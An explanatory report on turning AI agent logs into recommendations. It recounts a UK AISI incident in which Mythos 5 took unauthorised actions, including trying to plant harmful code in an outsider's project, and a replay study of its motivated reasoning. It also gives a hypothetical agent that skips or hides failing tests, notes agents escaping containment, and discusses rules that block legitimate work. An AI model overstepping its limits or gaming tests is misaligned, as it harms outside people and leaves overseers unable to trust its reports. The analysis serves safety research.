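On the spreadsheet tasks, the gain was 30.4 percentage points with Insights Generator and 16.2 with the rival, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). On the longer tasks, neither report made much difference. The agent did slightly worse after engineers followed the rival report, but a change that small could easily be noise. All the engineers in a group received the same report, so the experiment compares individual reports rather than the two systems' output in general.

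The experiment had no group of engineers working without a report, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reports and how much from 90 minutes of skilled work. A related test suggests that the work itself accounts for much of the gain. Without seeing any logs or reports, a coding agent raised the spreadsheet score from about 0.43 to 0.78. With reports from Insights Generator it reached 0.84, so it achieved roughly 85% of the improvement with only the scaffold's code to work from.

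Reports helped more on the longer tasks, where the coding agent's best version solved 42 of 144 tasks with reports and 35 without. But this was a single trial, and the researchers picked the best version by its test score. The analysis cost about $174 for each round of changes. With that cost capped at $50, the best version solved 34 tasks.

Advice can also be much better or worse than it looks. When 12 experts rated the findings in one report from each system, the averages were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts agreed little with each other, so their ratings are weak evidence about either system, but they do suggest that a team can't judge a recommendation well just by reading it. All these tests measured task success, so a team with a safety problem would also need to check that a change that raises the score doesn't encourage shortcuts.

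### When the fault is in the test

Logs can show that the fault lies in the task rather than the agent. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, the simulation of airline customer service. They started with two warning signs: a success rate below 5% across all agents, and relatively more failures among more capable agents. The second sign helps distinguish faulty tasks from hard ones. Weaker agents should fail more often on a task that is merely hard, but a wrong answer key can penalise an agent for following the airline's policy correctly.

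After each task was checked by hand, nine of the faults were attributed to conflicts with the policy, eight to ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight to errors in the database or grading. Each type requires a different repair, so a recommendation to "fix the benchmark" would have been too vague to be useful.

The original score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks was 48% too low, judging by the 40.0% given earlier for the sound tasks. These scores also imply that agents consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

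Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty tasks instead of repairing them and rerunning the agents. On repaired versions, agents might score above or below 40%. The researchers also looked for faults among tasks with very low success rates, and removing the hardest tasks raises the score on any benchmark, so part of the increase is automatic. The manual checks are therefore better evidence of the faults than the doubled score. Transluce's repair of InterCode was a stronger test because it kept the tasks and changed only the suspected cause.

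The same logs also showed a weakness in the agents. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception to the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores. An airline could reasonably conclude both that the benchmark had underestimated its agent and that there should be a limit on the refunds the agent can issue.

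### UK AISI's replay of its July incident

The most careful recent test of an explanation followed an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

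In the log, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. If so, the obvious recommendation would be to tell agents more clearly who and what is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation at UK AISI. They made use of compaction, in which an agent on a long task replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so that it has room to continue. The test had four steps:

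1. They produced a summary of the run up to the point just before the attack.
2. They edited it, in up to 16 places, to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the tool results, so no action could reach anyone.
4. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same edited summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

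After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The rate dropped, to 3 of 25 samples, only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and telling the model that its target was real would not have been an effective remedy at that point in the run. An explicit prohibition worked much better, but nobody could have learned that by reading the original log. With only 25 samples, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, so relying on the prohibition alone would be reckless.

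The replay could be interpreted in other ways. The new information arrived late, when the model already had a plan, and sometimes contradicted other statements in the summary. Clear information at the start of a run might work better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task usually appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary. They did not establish how well the same prohibition would work in those instructions.

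They favour a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning, where the model leans towards conclusions that let it finish the task. To test this, they listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

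The researchers suspect that training which favours completing tasks causes this, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training. Logs from the test could not confirm or rule out this cause.

#### Other causes and other remedies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a separate analysis of the same events, counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way much less. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct in the most serious of the nine runs "a severe form of dishonesty".

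Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved well, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models recognised a test. This disagreement affects whether to recommend switching to a newer model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

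GPT-5.5 also never reached that stage, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task. A team that saw only the 0% might recommend GPT-5.5 as safe, even though it could behave worse in a setting with fewer obstacles.

UK AISI also contributed by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some of the challenges also contained mistakes. XenoSpectrum reports that their instructions barred the agent from a network it needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI said that challenges without an apparent solution had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to manipulate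 people.

These causes closely resemble the three explanations for the date-parser run: too much access, an unclear instruction and a faulty task. Each also has its own remedy. UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is sensible because it limits the damage whatever caused the model's behaviour. But the change doesn't protect people who use the model with internet access, who depend on Anthropic's training and safeguards.

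### Advice that comes with a verdict

A tool that recommends action will often present all of this as a single line, such as "The agent cheated. Block test edits." People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues described earlier, an assistant's wrong verdicts made people less accurate.

A recommendation may be harder to resist than a verdict, because a reader who checks it will find some support. A developer who opens the log at event 8 will see the skip mark and conclude that the advice was right. But the mark shows only that the test was skipped. The developer would have to read the test to find out whether it was faulty, and the recommendation gives no reason to do so. As with summaries, it helps if the reviewer writes down a possible cause before seeing the tool's advice.

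Even experts with full access to the logs revise their explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The assessment contradicts the explanation the company gave in July, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A permanent rule based on the July explanation would have needed reconsidering within six weeks.

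Incidents that look alike can also have different causes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped this year's incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had done so on purpose. Martin saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Monitoring is an attractive recommendation because it applies whatever the cause, but the monitors need testing too, given what Anthropic's newer ones would have missed.

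Restrictions are the easiest recommendation to make after a failure, but together they can block a lot of legitimate work. If a team adds a rule after each incident, and each rule independently blocks 1% of legitimate tasks, 30 rules will block about 26% of them (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>). The logs of the original failures can't show these blocked tasks, because they occur in later runs. Developers may also start approving every exception without reading it, in which case the rules still delay work but provide little protection.

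A log mostly records what the agent did, so recommendations based on it tend to be about the agent. It usually can't show why somebody switched on internet access, why nobody noticed that a task was impossible, or how a developer trained the model. To find out, a reviewer has to ask the people involved. They are more likely to mention their own mistakes if the reviewer makes clear, as the AAIB does, that the purpose is not to assign blame.

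### A form for recommendations

A short form can keep the finding, the explanation and the advice apart. It needs five fields, which a reviewer might complete like this for the date parser:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer's instruction, the failure at event 7, the skip mark at event 8 and the final message. Five similar cases in 1,000 runs last month. |
| Rival explanation | The skipped test may be wrong. Nobody has compared it with the specification. |
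| Proposed change | Tell agents not to edit, skip or delete tests, and to report any test they believe is wrong. |
| Test | Restart the run after event 7, 20 times with the change and 20 times without it. Repeat on other tasks with a failing test. |
| Who decides | The lead developer, with a reply within two weeks and a review after three months. |

The evidence field should contain only events and counts that another person can look up. "The agent tried to deceive the developer" belongs under explanations, since it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the log. If the reviewer can't think of a rival explanation, a colleague who has seen the evidence but not the recommendation may well think of one. Here, the reviewer should read the skipped test before proposing anything, which would take a few minutes.

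The test should measure the harm the team wants to prevent, not just the exact act in the log. In this invented example, the team restarts the date-parser run after event 7 under three conditions:

| Condition | Skipped the test | Hid the failure another way | Reported the failure or fixed the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Clearer instruction | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Read-only test files | 0 | 7 | 13 |

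With read-only files, the agent added no skip marks, but in seven runs it hid the failure in some other way, such as by changing which tests the software runs. The team would have missed these runs if it had counted only skip marks. The clearer instruction left four bad runs out of 20, compared with seven for read-only files. That difference could easily be chance, so the team might choose the instruction because it takes less work, or use both. It should also try the change on tasks where developers want new tests, to see how much legitimate work it prevents.

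The table omits repairing the faulty test because the agent would then have had nothing to skip. To evaluate that remedy, reviewers would need to measure whether checking tests for faults beforehand reduces skips across many tasks.

Whoever decides on a recommendation should have authority over what it would change and understand the downsides of changing it. For a project's test files, this is probably the lead developer. After the July incident, UK AISI could change its own test environment, but only Anthropic could change how it trains its models, so a separate recommendation for each would have been more useful than one addressed to both. Recipients should also have to reply in writing, as they do to AAIB recommendations, even if they reject the advice. Their reasons may include facts that the reviewer couldn't have found in the log.

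A team facing serious harm shouldn't wait for all this before it acts. UK AISI says it contained the July incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but published its investigation of the model's behaviour almost three months later. A team can impose a temporary restriction immediately, before confirming the cause, provided the restriction has an expiry date so that somebody has to justify keeping it once the team knows more.
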